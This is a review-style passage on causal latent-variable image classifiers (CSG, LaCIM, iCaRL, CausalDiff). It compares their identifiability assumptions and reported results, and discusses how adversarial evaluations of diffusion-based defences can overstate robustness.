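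### Photographs and drawings

The other tests used three image collections. ImageCLEF-DA has 12 classes of photographs from three sources. PACS has seven classes in four styles: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. VLCS has five classes from four photographic datasets. For each collection, the table shows the average of the published accuracies on four tasks.

| Method | ImageCLEF-DA | PACS | VLCS |
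|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 78.9% | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| Merged model | 83.1% | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| CSG | 83.3% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| CSG-ind | 83.7% | 88.0% | 81.6% |
| CSG-DA | 84.3% | 88.2% | 82.0% |

The merged model achieves most of the improvement over the ordinary network. Separating s from v adds 0.2 to 0.4 points, and assuming independence adds a little more. CSG-ind beat the merged model in every task, but basic CSG did so in only nine of the 14 tasks, including the two with digits. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that their methods beat the merged model in all cases.

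It is also unclear how much the generative part contributed. Explaining an image involves many more numbers than predicting its label, so Liu and colleagues scaled down the second term of the objective, choosing the largest weight that kept validation accuracy near 100%. For CSG on ImageCLEF-DA, that weight was one hundred-millionth. Each image has 150,528 colour values, but even with a mean squared error of 0.1 per value, reconstruction would add less than 0.001 to the training loss, compared with about 0.1 for a correct label predicted with 90% confidence. The theorems assume that the model fits both the images and the labels, but such a small weight does little to make it fit the images.

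The ordinary network's figures in the table came from earlier papers with the same general setup, but CSG had additional layers, so some of the gap may be due to differences in architecture or tuning.

For PACS and VLCS, the "single" training domain was a pool of three domains, with the fourth held out for testing. Pooling creates a spurious correlation if, say, dogs make up a larger share of the sketches than of the photos. It also shows the model each class in several styles, which helps it to separate class from style. Liu and colleagues ran a further test on PACS in which they trained on one style and tested on art:

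| Training style | Ordinary network | CSG | CSG-ind | DAN (rival adaptation method) | CSG-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 78.9% | 78.4% | 78.9% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| Photos | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Sketches | 64.2% | 63.7% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 65.7% |

The advantage over the ordinary network almost disappeared, and DAN beat CSG-DA in two of the three tasks. This fits the researchers' explanation of when CSG helps. A training set made up only of sketches doesn't show the same class in different styles, and it contains no correlation between class and style to remove. They give the same reason for CSG-DA's small lead on ImageCLEF-DA, where two other adaptation methods came close to it or sometimes beat it. CSG does not need domain labels, but its best results on natural images came from training sets that mixed several domains.

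### Adversarial attacks

Liu and colleagues suggest that v could also include adversarial noise too faint for people to see, but they did not test CSG under attack. Their theorems don't cover attacks either, because they deal with changes in the distribution of s and v that leave the mechanisms unchanged. An attacker alters the finished image and can choose the change by following the encoder's gradient. CSG also predicts with the encoder alone, so it does not try to measure how well each label explains the image at test time, as deep Bayes and analysis by synthesis do.

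## LaCIM and iCaRL: using several training domains to remove confounding

CSG, Liu and colleagues' model, is designed to find the cause of the label from one training domain. LaCIM and iCaRL, two models from the same period, compare several domains in which the latent factors are correlated to different degrees. If a background appears with a label less often in one domain than in another, it probably doesn't determine the label.

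### A confounder whose influence varies

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2021) propose Latent Causal Invariance Models (LaCIM) in *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*. As in CSG, the factor s causes both the image x and the label y, and the factor v causes only the image. To explain why s and v are correlated, LaCIM adds an unobserved confounder that influences both. A domain variable changes the confounder and the strength of its influence.

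In the paper's example, each domain is a photographer and the confounder is the time and weather. One who likes sunny mornings may photograph mostly dogs on grass, and one who goes out on snowy evenings may photograph mostly cats on snow. Changing the photographer affects how often dogs appear on grass, but not what a dog on grass looks like or whether it is a dog. LaCIM therefore assumes, as CSG does, that only p(s, v) changes between domains.

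The weather influences both the scene and which animal appears, so the scene becomes a clue to the label. A predictor that uses only s avoids this confounding, but s is hard to find. Training requires only a domain index showing which images came from the same photographer, with no record of the weather or the photographer's habits.

### When several domains identify the cause

Suppose dogs and cats are equally common. In one photographer's pictures, 90% of the dogs and 10% of the cats are on grass, and in another's, 60% of the dogs and 40% of the cats are. An animal on grass is a dog with probability 90% in the first domain and 60% in the second. A model that used the scene as s would need the same p(y|s) in both domains, so it could not fit both. If the two photographers had the same habits, the second set of pictures would only add more data of the same kind.

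The identification theorem of Sun and colleagues assumes a perfect fit to the data, as CSG's does, but in every training domain. Like CSG's theorem, it then recovers s with none of v mixed in. It also recovers v without any of s, which CSG's theorem does not promise. Its main conditions are these:

- As for CSG, the image equals a smooth, invertible function of s and v plus independent noise, and neither factor determines the other.
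- The confounder has a finite number of values, R. Within one domain and for one value of the confounder, s and v are independent and follow distributions from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian.
- There are at least R training domains. The number of domains times R must also exceed the number of parameters that describe the distribution of s, and likewise for v.
- The distributions of s and v change in enough different ways across these combinations of domain and confounder value.

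The experiments use far fewer training domains than the theorem requires. An earlier version of the paper, *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (2020), gives each factor 32 dimensions for coloured digits and 64 for brain scans, with two training domains in both cases. A Gaussian has two parameters per dimension, so the theorem would require at least 65 combinations of domain and confounder value for the digits and 129 for the scans. Two domains allow at most two confounder values, so there are at most four combinations. Sun and colleagues name the required number of domains as a possible drawback.

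The theorem also assumes that the label is numerical. For class labels, a second theorem shows only that there are identifiable models arbitrarily close to the true one. This result is weaker because the true model itself may not be identifiable.

In simulations with only two dimensions per factor, telling the domains apart helped. Sun and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned factors and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. For s, the average was 0.71 when they pooled the domains and ignored the domain index, and 0.84 with either three or five indexed domains. For v, it was 0.41 with pooled domains, 0.63 with three indexed domains and 0.71 with five. The total amount of data was the same for three domains as for five.

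### Searching for the factors behind an image

LaCIM's training objective is CSG's, summed over the domains. All the domains share one decoder, p(x|s, v), and one label predictor, p(y|s), but each has its own distribution p(s, v) and its own version of the encoder. At test time, an image from a new domain has no encoder of its own. LaCIM therefore predicts in two steps:

1. Search for the values of s and v that maximise log p(x|s, v) − λₛ‖s‖² − λᵥ‖v‖².
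2. Use that s in p(y|s) and choose the most probable label.

The two penalties, with positive weights λₛ and λᵥ, keep the factors from growing too large. The paper prints plus signs, which would favor large values, but the penalties' stated purpose requires minus signs. As in analysis by synthesis, the search tries several starting points and improves the best one.

This search never uses p(s, v), so the training correlation cannot bias it directly. The drawback appears with ambiguous images, such as the scrawl best read as a 5 at one school and a 3 at the other. LaCIM's likelihood is the same for both readings, so the result depends on the penalty or the starting point. Its predictor can be right in every domain only if the images leave little doubt about s.

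### LaCIM's results

Sun and colleagues tested LaCIM on three datasets:

- **NICO** contains photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow. The researchers divided them into 8 or 14 training domains with different mixtures. Dogs made up 60% to 90% of the animals on snow in every training domain, but only 20% in the test domain.
- **Colored MNIST** here has the labels "0 to 4" and "5 to 9", without the random label errors of the original version. Colour agreed with the label 95% and 99% of the time in the two training domains and 10% of the time in the test domain.
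- **ADNI** contains brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. The researchers separated two training domains and a test domain by age, and then by the level of tau, a protein associated with the disease.

The table gives average accuracy in the test domain over ten runs. DANN and MMD-AAE train features to look alike in every domain. DIVA is a variational autoencoder with separate latent variables for the domain, the label and everything else. IRM is the method of Arjovsky and colleagues. The merged model is a version of LaCIM that does not separate s from v.

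| Method | NICO, 8 domains | NICO, 14 domains | Colored MNIST | ADNI, by age | ADNI, by tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 60.3% | 59.3% | 91.9% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| DANN | 58.9% | 60.1% | 84.8% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| MMD-AAE | 60.8% | 64.8% | 92.5% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| DIVA | 58.8% | 58.1% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| IRM | 61.4% | 62.8% | 92.9% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
| Merged model | 60.4% | 64.3% | 93.6% | 62.7% | 66.6% |
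| LaCIM | 63.2% | 66.4% | 96.6% | 63.8% | 67.3% |

LaCIM came first in every column, and on Colored MNIST it made fewer than half as many errors as the ordinary network. The other margins were small. The age test had only 63 patients, so LaCIM's lead over the merged model was less than one patient per run. A classifier that always answered "mild cognitive impairment" would have scored 56% on that test.

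Sun and colleagues suggest that LaCIM did better on NICO with 14 training domains than with 8 because the extra domains made the diversity condition easier to satisfy. LaCIM gained 3.2 points, but the merged model gained 3.9 and MMD-AAE gained 4.0, although neither separates s from v. Whatever helped those two methods may also explain LaCIM's gain.

The 2020 version also tests confounding more directly. The researchers made 120 new images by pasting the animal from one photograph into the scene of another, which amounts to setting the scene by intervention. LaCIM classified 55% of them correctly, and the five methods compared with it classified 49% to 50% correctly. With two classes, guessing scores 50%, and on 120 images chance often moves a score by five points. The test therefore gives little evidence that LaCIM had learned to recognise the animals independently of their surroundings.

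That version also covers the original Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong and the colour depends on the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. This makes colour an effect of the label, which LaCIM's graph does not allow. Sun and colleagues added a penalty that pushes predictions to be similar across domains, and their method scored 67.6%, compared with 67.2% for IRM. IRM's results varied by 3.8 points between runs, so the two methods performed about equally well.

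### iCaRL: latent variables that influence one another

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a model that allows for effects of the label. In 2022 they published it as *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and named it iCaRL. IRM guarantees good predictions in new domains only when both the representation and the classifier are linear, and they wanted a guarantee without that restriction.

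iCaRL has any number of latent variables. Each may be a cause of the label, an effect of it or merely correlated with it, and they may influence one another in any pattern without loops. Two mechanisms must stay the same across domains: the one that produces the image from the latent variables, and the one that produces the label from its direct causes. The second can even become noisier, as long as the average label for given causes stays the same.

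In return for this flexibility, iCaRL must assume that there are no unobserved confounders. In the photographer example, the weather would have to be a latent variable that the model recovers from the picture. That might work for sunlight, but the image may contain no information about the photographer's working hours.

The method has three phases.

**Recovering the latent variables.** Write u for the latent variables and e for the domain. An ordinary variational autoencoder cannot identify u, because many different sets of latent variables explain the same images equally well. An earlier model, the identifiable variational autoencoder, solved this by letting the distribution of u depend on another observed variable. It also assumed that the latent variables are independent once that variable is known. This assumption fails if the variable is the label and the label has two causes, which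 become dependent once the label is known, like the rain and the sprinkler behind a wet lawn. iCaRL therefore uses a prior that permits such dependence:

p(u|y, e) = Q(u) exp[T(u) · λ(y, e)] / Z(y, e)

Here Q(u) is a fixed base function. T(u) is a list of features of the latent variables, some computed by a neural network that can represent dependence between the variables. The label and domain determine the weights λ. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it is too hard to compute, so the usual training objective cannot fit this prior. Lu and colleagues instead match the gradient of the log prior with respect to u to that of the encoder's log-probability. Since Z does not depend on u, it disappears from the gradient.

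**Finding the causes of the label.** Conditioning on the label makes two of its causes more dependent but two of its effects less dependent, because the effects are correlated through the label. iCaRL therefore tests every pair of latent variables with and without conditioning on the label, and keeps the pairs whose dependence increases. This requires at least two causes, and Lu and colleagues treat a single cause separately. The test can also select an indirect cause, such as the weather forecast that led someone to turn on the sprinkler. With enough data this does no harm, because an indirect cause adds no information about the label once the direct causes are known.

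**Predicting.** In its last phase, iCaRL trains a classifier on only the selected latent variables. For a new image, it finds their values with the same search that LaCIM uses.

### What each model must know about the domains

LaCIM's theorem requires a domain index for every training image. iCaRL's theorem requires enough different combinations of label and domain. If the label is numerical or has many classes, the labels alone may provide enough variation without a domain index. With few classes, iCaRL requires the index too. Neither model requires a domain index for test images.

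| | LaCIM | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Domain index in training | required | required unless the labels vary enough |
| Variation required | domains × confounder values > parameters of each factor | combinations of label and domain > features in T |
| Unobserved confounder of the latent variables | allowed | not allowed |
| Latent variables that are effects of the label | not allowed | allowed |

iCaRL's experiments don't meet its requirement either. On Colored MNIST it had ten latent variables, and the theorem assigns each at least two features in T, so it would need at least 21 combinations. Two labels and two training domains give four.

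In LaCIM's theory, the confounder can link s and v within a domain, but the implementation that Sun and colleagues described in 2020 starts each domain's prior from a Gaussian without correlations. Lu and colleagues also object that LaCIM treats s and v as independent within each domain, which is true of that implementation but not of the theory. Such a prior can represent a photographer who sees more dogs and more grass than another, but not one whose dogs are on grass more often than the other animals they photograph.

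### iCaRL's results

The first test was a regression problem with one cause and one effect of the label. The effect was fairly reliable in the two training domains, where its noise had standard deviations of 0.2 and 2, but useless in the test domain, where the standard deviation rose to 100. The input was either these two variables or a ten-dimensional mixture of them. The table gives the average squared error in the test domain. I added the last column, which follows from the label's variance of 1.

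| Input | Ordinary network | IRM | iCaRL | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two variables themselves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Linear mixture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Nonlinear mixture | 220.79 | 149.60 | 28.16 | 1 |

In the last row, which Lu and colleagues emphasise, iCaRL's error was far below the others but still 28 times that of a program that ignores the input. In the first two rows, iCaRL did no better than that program, while the ordinary network and IRM were almost perfect, though Lu and colleagues describe the three methods as comparable there. They suggest that recovering the latent variables only up to a nonlinear transformation turned an easy linear problem into a harder one. Identifiability did matter in the nonlinear case, where using an ordinary variational autoencoder in the first phase raised the error to about 1,175.

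The results on images were much better. Lu and colleagues used the original Colored MNIST, with its label errors, and a version with pictures of clothing. On both, a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. The two IRM games are variants of IRM based on game theory.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.5% | 22.5% |
| Training on the worst domain | 15.2% | 29.2% |
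| IRM | 62.8% | 55.3% |
| IRM game, fixed representation | 59.9% | 69.3% |
| IRM game, learned representation | 49.1% | 70.2% |
| iCaRL | 68.8% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary network on grey images | 71.4% | 74.7% |

iCaRL came within three points of a network that never saw the colours. When the researchers changed one of the latent variables it had selected as causes, the redrawn digit changed shape and kept its colour. Changing one it had rejected altered only the colour. The lead over IRM on digits is less certain than the table suggests, since Sun and colleagues measured 67.2% for IRM in a similar test.

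On VLCS, one of the photograph collections used to test CSG, iCaRL averaged 81.8%, compared with 78.4% for LaCIM, 78.1% for IRM and 77.4% for an ordinary network. In the CSG tests, CSG-ind came within 0.2 points of iCaRL's average without a domain index, and even the merged model came within one point. Differences in architecture and tuning could explain gaps that small, so the VLCS result is weak evidence that the search for causes helps.

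That search was unreliable in a small replication, Alexandru's *Non-factorised identifiable variational autoencoders for causal discovery and out-of-distribution generalisation*. Alexandru recovered the latent variables of the regression problem well, with correlations above 0.9, but the causal graphs inferred from them differed between identical training runs. Some had arrows in the wrong direction, and in one graph every variable caused every other. The replication did not test the pairwise rule, because it used a standard graph-finding algorithm on a problem with only one cause. The independence test is also slow, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples. A second experiment, on images of simple shapes, failed to converge, probably because of a programming error.

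### What invariance alone can identify

Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, asked how much the stability of a mechanism reveals about latent causes. They assumed ideal conditions, with unlimited data and infinitely many domains in which interventions set all the latent variables to arbitrary values. The goal was a predictor with the smallest worst-case error across these domains.

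They proved that the best predictor from image to label is unique, but that the latent variables behind it are not. Suppose the label is u₁ + u₂ plus noise. A model could instead use w₁ = u₁ + u₂ and w₂ = u₁, and predict the label from w₁ alone. It would make the same predictions in every domain, but with one cause of the label instead of two. So the ambiguity remains even if the label must depend linearly on the latent variables.

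The result is consistent with the theorems for LaCIM and iCaRL, which also restrict the distributions of the latent variables and how they change. It shows that those extra assumptions are essential for identifying the causes. Bing and colleagues point out that the ambiguity does not harm robust prediction, because prediction depends only on the complete path from image to label. A classifier could therefore be robust without recovering the true causes, but iCaRL's second phase depends on recovering them.

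Real training sets also have few domains, and predicting beyond their range requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. iCaRL's regression test illustrates the difficulty, since the noise in the test domain was 50 times larger than in the noisier training domain.

### Fewer assumptions about how domains differ

Much of the later theory assumes that each domain changes only one latent variable, or that the researcher knows which domains change the same one. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) removes both assumptions. Several mechanisms may change at once, the researcher need not know which, and a change may weaken a cause's influence without removing it. The function that turns latent variables into observations need not be linear or have any other particular form.

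Several assumptions remain:

- That function must be smooth, invertible and the same in every domain, and it adds no noise.
- The latent variables must form a causal graph without loops, and the graph has no place for a confounder outside them.
- Each latent variable must equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, although the size of the noise may depend on the causes.
- The mechanisms must change in sufficiently varied ways, which rules out relationships that are linear in every domain.

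Under these conditions, the data determine the whole causal graph. The minimum number of domains is

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1

where n is the number of latent variables and S the number of them without effects among the others. E and T count the links and triangles in an undirected version of the graph, which also links any two causes of the same variable. For the photographers, take three latent variables: the weather, the animal and the scene, with arrows from the weather to the other two. Then n = 3, E = 2, T = 0 and S = 2, so the theorem requires at least 12 domains. LaCIM and iCaRL used two on Colored MNIST.

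Even with 12 domains, a recovered variable may still contain information about some of its direct causes. Ng and colleagues prove that this can happen with any direct cause that also directly causes all of the variable's effects. The animal has no effects among the latent variables, so all of its direct causes meet this condition, and the recovered "animal" may be a mixture of animal and weather. A classifier trained on it could still pick up the confounder. The theorem does not involve a label, and having one might help to separate the two. Ng and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data with three latent variables, and leave real data to future work.

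## CausalDiff and the move to natural images

Deep CAMA had low accuracy even on unaltered photographs. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the variational autoencoder with a diffusion model, which generates photographs much better. The resulting classifier is about 90% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it is reportedly more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained networks in the paper's comparison. No one appears to have checked this result independently, and similar defences have lost much of their reported robustness when other researchers attacked them.

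### A diffusion model with two latent factors

To train a diffusion model, researchers add varying amounts of random noise to images and teach a network to predict the noise. The trained network generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step.

CausalDiff's network also receives two latent factors: s, which causes the label, and v, which affects only the image. The model has the factorisation

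p(x, y, s, v) = p(s) p(v) p(y|s) p(x|s, v)

The arrows are the same as in CSG, but s and v are independent here. An encoder estimates s and v for each training image. The network predicts the noise more accurately when these estimates describe the image well. Its average error gives a lower bound on log p(x|s, v), up to a constant, so the denoising error replaces the reconstruction term in an autoencoder's ELBO.

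Zhang, Bi and colleagues treat an adversarial perturbation as one of the factors that do not cause the label. If v absorbs the perturbation, a classifier that uses only s will ignore it. But the model learns v from unattacked images, so v represents the variation found in ordinary photographs, and a perturbation may still affect s.

### Keeping the factors apart

The training objective uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. CausalDiff maximises

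I(x; s, v) + I(y; s) − I(s; v) − λ I(x; s, v)

Here I(x; s, v) rewards factors that describe the image, I(y; s) rewards an s that predicts the label, and I(s; v) is a penalty for overlap between the factors. The final term limits how much detail about the image the factors can hold, which is why the researchers call the objective a causal information bottleneck. The same quantity appears with both signs, but training estimates it in two different ways. In practice, training minimises

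denoising error + 0.01 × label error + 0.00001 × overlap + 0.01 × KL(q(s, v|x) ‖ p(s, v))

A small network estimates the overlap by predicting s from v. The estimate is the average log-probability the network gives to an image's s given that image's own v, minus the average given the v of a random other image. If v reveals that a picture shows a ship, the first average is higher. Without the overlap term, the objective reduces to the ELBO that Sun and colleagues used for LaCIM.

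Like deep CAMA's independence assumption, the penalty can make it harder to separate the true factors correctly when they are correlated. If cows mostly stand on grass, the model can reduce the overlap by moving the predictable part of the background into s, where it also helps predict the label.

### From an attacked image to a label

CausalDiff classifies an image in three steps:

1. **Purify the image.** Five gradient steps change the pixels so that the diffusion network, running without s and v, predicts added noise more accurately. This should make the image more probable. The added noise is always light, because heavy noise would drown out the perturbation.
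2. **Find the factors.** Starting from the encoder's s and v, ten more gradient steps adjust them to reduce the denoising error for the purified image. Each step averages the error over ten noise levels.
3. **Predict the label from s.**

The search for the factors resembles those in LaCIM and analysis by synthesis, and it is slow. CausalDiff takes 4.97 seconds per image on an A6000 graphics processor, and nearly all of that time goes to the search. An ordinary network of the type it uses as its encoder takes 0.011 seconds, so CausalDiff takes about 450 times as long.

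### Reported results

Zhang, Bi and colleagues tested CausalDiff on 512 randomly chosen images. Their main test was AutoAttack, a standard set of three attacks that use gradients and one that uses only the model's outputs. They ran it with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. They also used StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, with ε = 0.05. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. RDC combines purification with a diffusion model that receives the label directly, so it has no separate causal factors.

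| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, L∞ | AutoAttack, L2 | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |
| Adversarial training with L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% | 47.72% |
| DiffPure | 87.50% | 53.12% | 75.59% | 12.89% | 47.20% |
| Deep CAMA | 32.19% | 3.38% | 5.53% | 27.54% | 12.15% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
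| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |

CausalDiff's average is 38.5 points above that of the network trained on L∞ attacks, but three quarters of that lead comes from StAdv, an attack not used to train either of the adversarially trained networks in the table. CausalDiff leads the L∞-trained network by 12.1 points on L∞ attacks and the L2-trained network by 1.6 points on L2 attacks. With 512 images, chance alone can move a score of 83% by about three points either way.

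CausalDiff's reported 56.25% accuracy on CIFAR-100 was measured under a single attack, AutoAttack with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained network in that comparison scored 42.67%. RDC scored 53.12%, correctly classifying only 16 fewer images than CausalDiff. CausalDiff's clean accuracy was 65.62%, almost ten percentage points below the adversarially trained network's.

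On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 types of sign, CausalDiff's clean accuracy was 97.85%. Its reported average of 82.62% combines 80.86% under each version of AutoAttack with 86.13% on images with added fog, which is not an attack. The best competing method, an adversarially trained network, averaged 77.69%. CausalDiff beat it by only two images under the L2 attack.

### What the causal part contributes

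The researchers also removed parts of CausalDiff and repeated the CIFAR-10 test.

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack, L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 90.23% | 83.01% |
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% |
| Search for s and v, without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% |
| The same, trained without the overlap penalty | not given | 65.04% |
| Encoder's s, with no search or purification | 91.99% | 0.00% |

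The overlap penalty adds 4.1 points, or 21 images. This is the most direct evidence that separating the factors helps. However, both versions have two latent factors, s and v, so the comparison doesn't show how well a single factor would do. A larger penalty made the diffusion model collapse. Without purification, the causal part is slightly less robust than the network trained on L∞ attacks.

The researchers also report that s clusters by class, while v shows no visible relation to class. This suggests that v contains little information about the label. But robustness depends more on s containing little information about nuisance factors, which clustering by class cannot show.

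The last row of the table raises the most serious question, which is whether the search corrects s or mainly makes the attack harder to compute. With the encoder alone, AutoAttack succeeded on every image, but ten gradient steps from the same starting point raised accuracy to 69.14%. Those steps use a learning rate of only 0.00001. If s barely moves, an image that fools the encoder should usually fool the version with the search too. Running such images through that version would be an easy way to check.

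### Why diffusion defences are hard to attack properly

Ordinary software computes the gradient for an attack on a diffusion defence by tracing each pixel's effect through many runs of a large network and storing the intermediate results of every run. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) report in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that storing these results exhausted the processor's memory after about 150 steps of a related defence that uses up to 1,500. Many earlier evaluations therefore used approximate gradients. Du and colleagues saved only the image at each step and recomputed the rest when needed, which gives the exact gradient with constant memory in about twice the time.

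One common approximation, BPDA, runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if purification had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works poorly for diffusion purifiers because, unlike simple filters, which return almost the same image, they substantially change even clean images, so the approximate gradient does not match the real one.

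CausalDiff needs fewer steps than most diffusion purifiers, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues write that their white-box attacks passed gradients through the entire pipeline. But its steps are gradient updates, so exact attack gradients require second derivatives. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu point out in *DiffBreak* (2025) that standard software leaves these out by default. They also found errors in earlier code meant to compute exact gradients. In one case, rounding could make the forward and backward calculations call the diffusion network at slightly different diffusion times.

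Randomness causes a separate problem, because a diffusion defence draws new noise each time it runs. An attacker can average the gradient over several runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT), but this may not be enough. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, compared attacks on the same image under different random noise. The perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.08, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. An attack using EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the best attack they found for one particular draw of noise, so even the averaged attack pointed largely in the wrong direction for the noise used in the test. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, also blame this averaging for ineffective evaluations.

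AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, which offers some protection against these errors, but random outputs can make it fail too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeded on more than 85%. *Keep It Real* (2025) cautions that making gradients difficult to compute does not make a model robust, because an attacker with enough resources can still compute them.

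### How the estimates fell

The table shows that estimates of DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 depend heavily on the method of attack. The BPDA and exact-gradient figures come from Du and colleagues, and Liu and Wei collected the others from earlier evaluations.

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 86.1% |
| Approximate gradients, in the original evaluation | 70.6% |
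| Two later re-evaluations | 46.8% and 45.8% |
| Exact gradients with EOT | 41.8% |
| Random noise held fixed | 16.8% |

Liu and Wei found that fixing the noise reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They regard the lower figures as the purifier's true robustness and attribute the difference to misleading gradients.

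The lowest figures assume a stronger attacker than most systems would face, since a deployed classifier would draw noise that the attacker could not know in advance. But an attacker may be able to resubmit the same image until one run gives the wrong label, a risk that Lucas and colleagues described for randomised defences in general. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several runs gave the wrong label, robust accuracy dropped below 20%. A majority vote over many runs helped, but a different attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels still reduced accuracy to about zero.

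None of these studies tested CausalDiff, but their results weaken part of the evidence for it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues report 88.48% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, nine images below clean accuracy. This is the only attack for which they mention averaging over random runs. An older purifier in their comparison had scored 54.9% on the same test, and exact gradients later reduced a version of that purifier to 6.1%. StAdv lowered CausalDiff's accuracy by only two images, and did not lower it at all without purification. Either the defence is almost immune to small spatial shifts or the attack never received a useful gradient.

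After the 2020 re-evaluation of deep Bayes, a convincing test of CausalDiff would need attacks designed for it. These attacks should use second derivatives, average over many more random runs and start from images that already fool the encoder. The DiffPure results give good reason to expect CausalDiff's accuracy to fall, but they can't be used to estimate by how much, because CausalDiff purifies images differently and classifies from s rather than the purified pixels.

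### Adding pretrained features to deep CAMA's graph

Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, used a less computationally demanding method for natural images. They kept a graph like deep CAMA's, with the label y, the manipulation m and the other causes z, but used both the image and its features from a pretrained VGG network as input. The autoencoder scores each label by how well that label explains both.

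The features solve the problem of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid scored 92.5% with features from a middle layer and 93.0% with features from a deeper one. The corresponding scores were 70.1% and 70.9% on CIFAR-100, and 47.3% and 69.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset. The researchers found that deeper features made the CIFAR classifiers less robust, which is a drawback for harder images because only the deeper features gave good accuracy on them. They reported only clean accuracy for Tiny-ImageNet.

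The hybrid's accuracy fell by less than ten points on both CIFAR datasets under FGSM with ε up to 0.2. Under 30 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed above 80% at ε = 0.05 and was about 50% at ε = 0.1. Used on its own, the VGG network had an accuracy below 20% with even smaller perturbations.

Zhao and colleagues say they measured PGD perturbations with the L2 norm. If so, a perturbation of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR image changes each colour value by less than half a step on the 255-step scale. The network trained on L2 attacks in the CausalDiff comparison kept 84.77% accuracy against perturbations five times as large. If ε instead limits the change to each pixel, as in the deep Bayes tests, 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255. Accuracy of 50% would then be so far above that of the best adversarially trained networks that the attack is more likely to have failed than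 the model to be that robust.

It is also doubtful that m contributes to the result. The researchers trained only on clean images with m = 0, and their training formula for that case omits the encoder for m. But the classifier samples m from this encoder at test time. If the code follows the published formulas, the encoder is untrained and the decoder has only ever received m = 0, so m would act as random noise. Deep CAMA trains this encoder on manipulated images or during fine-tuning. The hybrid also relies on VGG features and random sampling, as did the deep Bayes classifier that Tramèr and colleagues defeated.

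Zhao and colleagues attribute the hybrid's robustness to its greater interpretability. But two of their three measures of interpretability, the perturbation size and the number of steps a successful attack needs, are measures of robustness. The third is how much accuracy the model loses when it is retrained without the pixels that seem most important, with a larger loss counting as better. The hybrid lost the most, but the older generative classifier GBZ scored worse than plain VGG despite being more robust to attack.

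### Diffusion defences and adversarial training in 2026

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports some of the strongest recent results for adversarially trained networks. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a diffusion purifier that adds more noise than earlier ones and then keeps the result close to the original image. The purifier takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 47 seconds for the previous best. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack with L∞ perturbations.

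| Dataset and ε | Adversarial training (Huang and colleagues) | Diffusion defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.03% | 83.01% (CausalDiff) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 37.43% | 56.25% (CausalDiff) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 56.42% | 44.23% (NADD) |

Nguyen and colleagues describe their ImageNet result as a record among both purification and adversarial training methods, but the adversarially trained network in the table is 12 points more accurate. On the smaller images, CausalDiff leads if we accept its original evaluation, but on CIFAR-10 it beats the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison by only 7.7 points. DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell by more than three times that much when researchers replaced approximate gradients with better ones.

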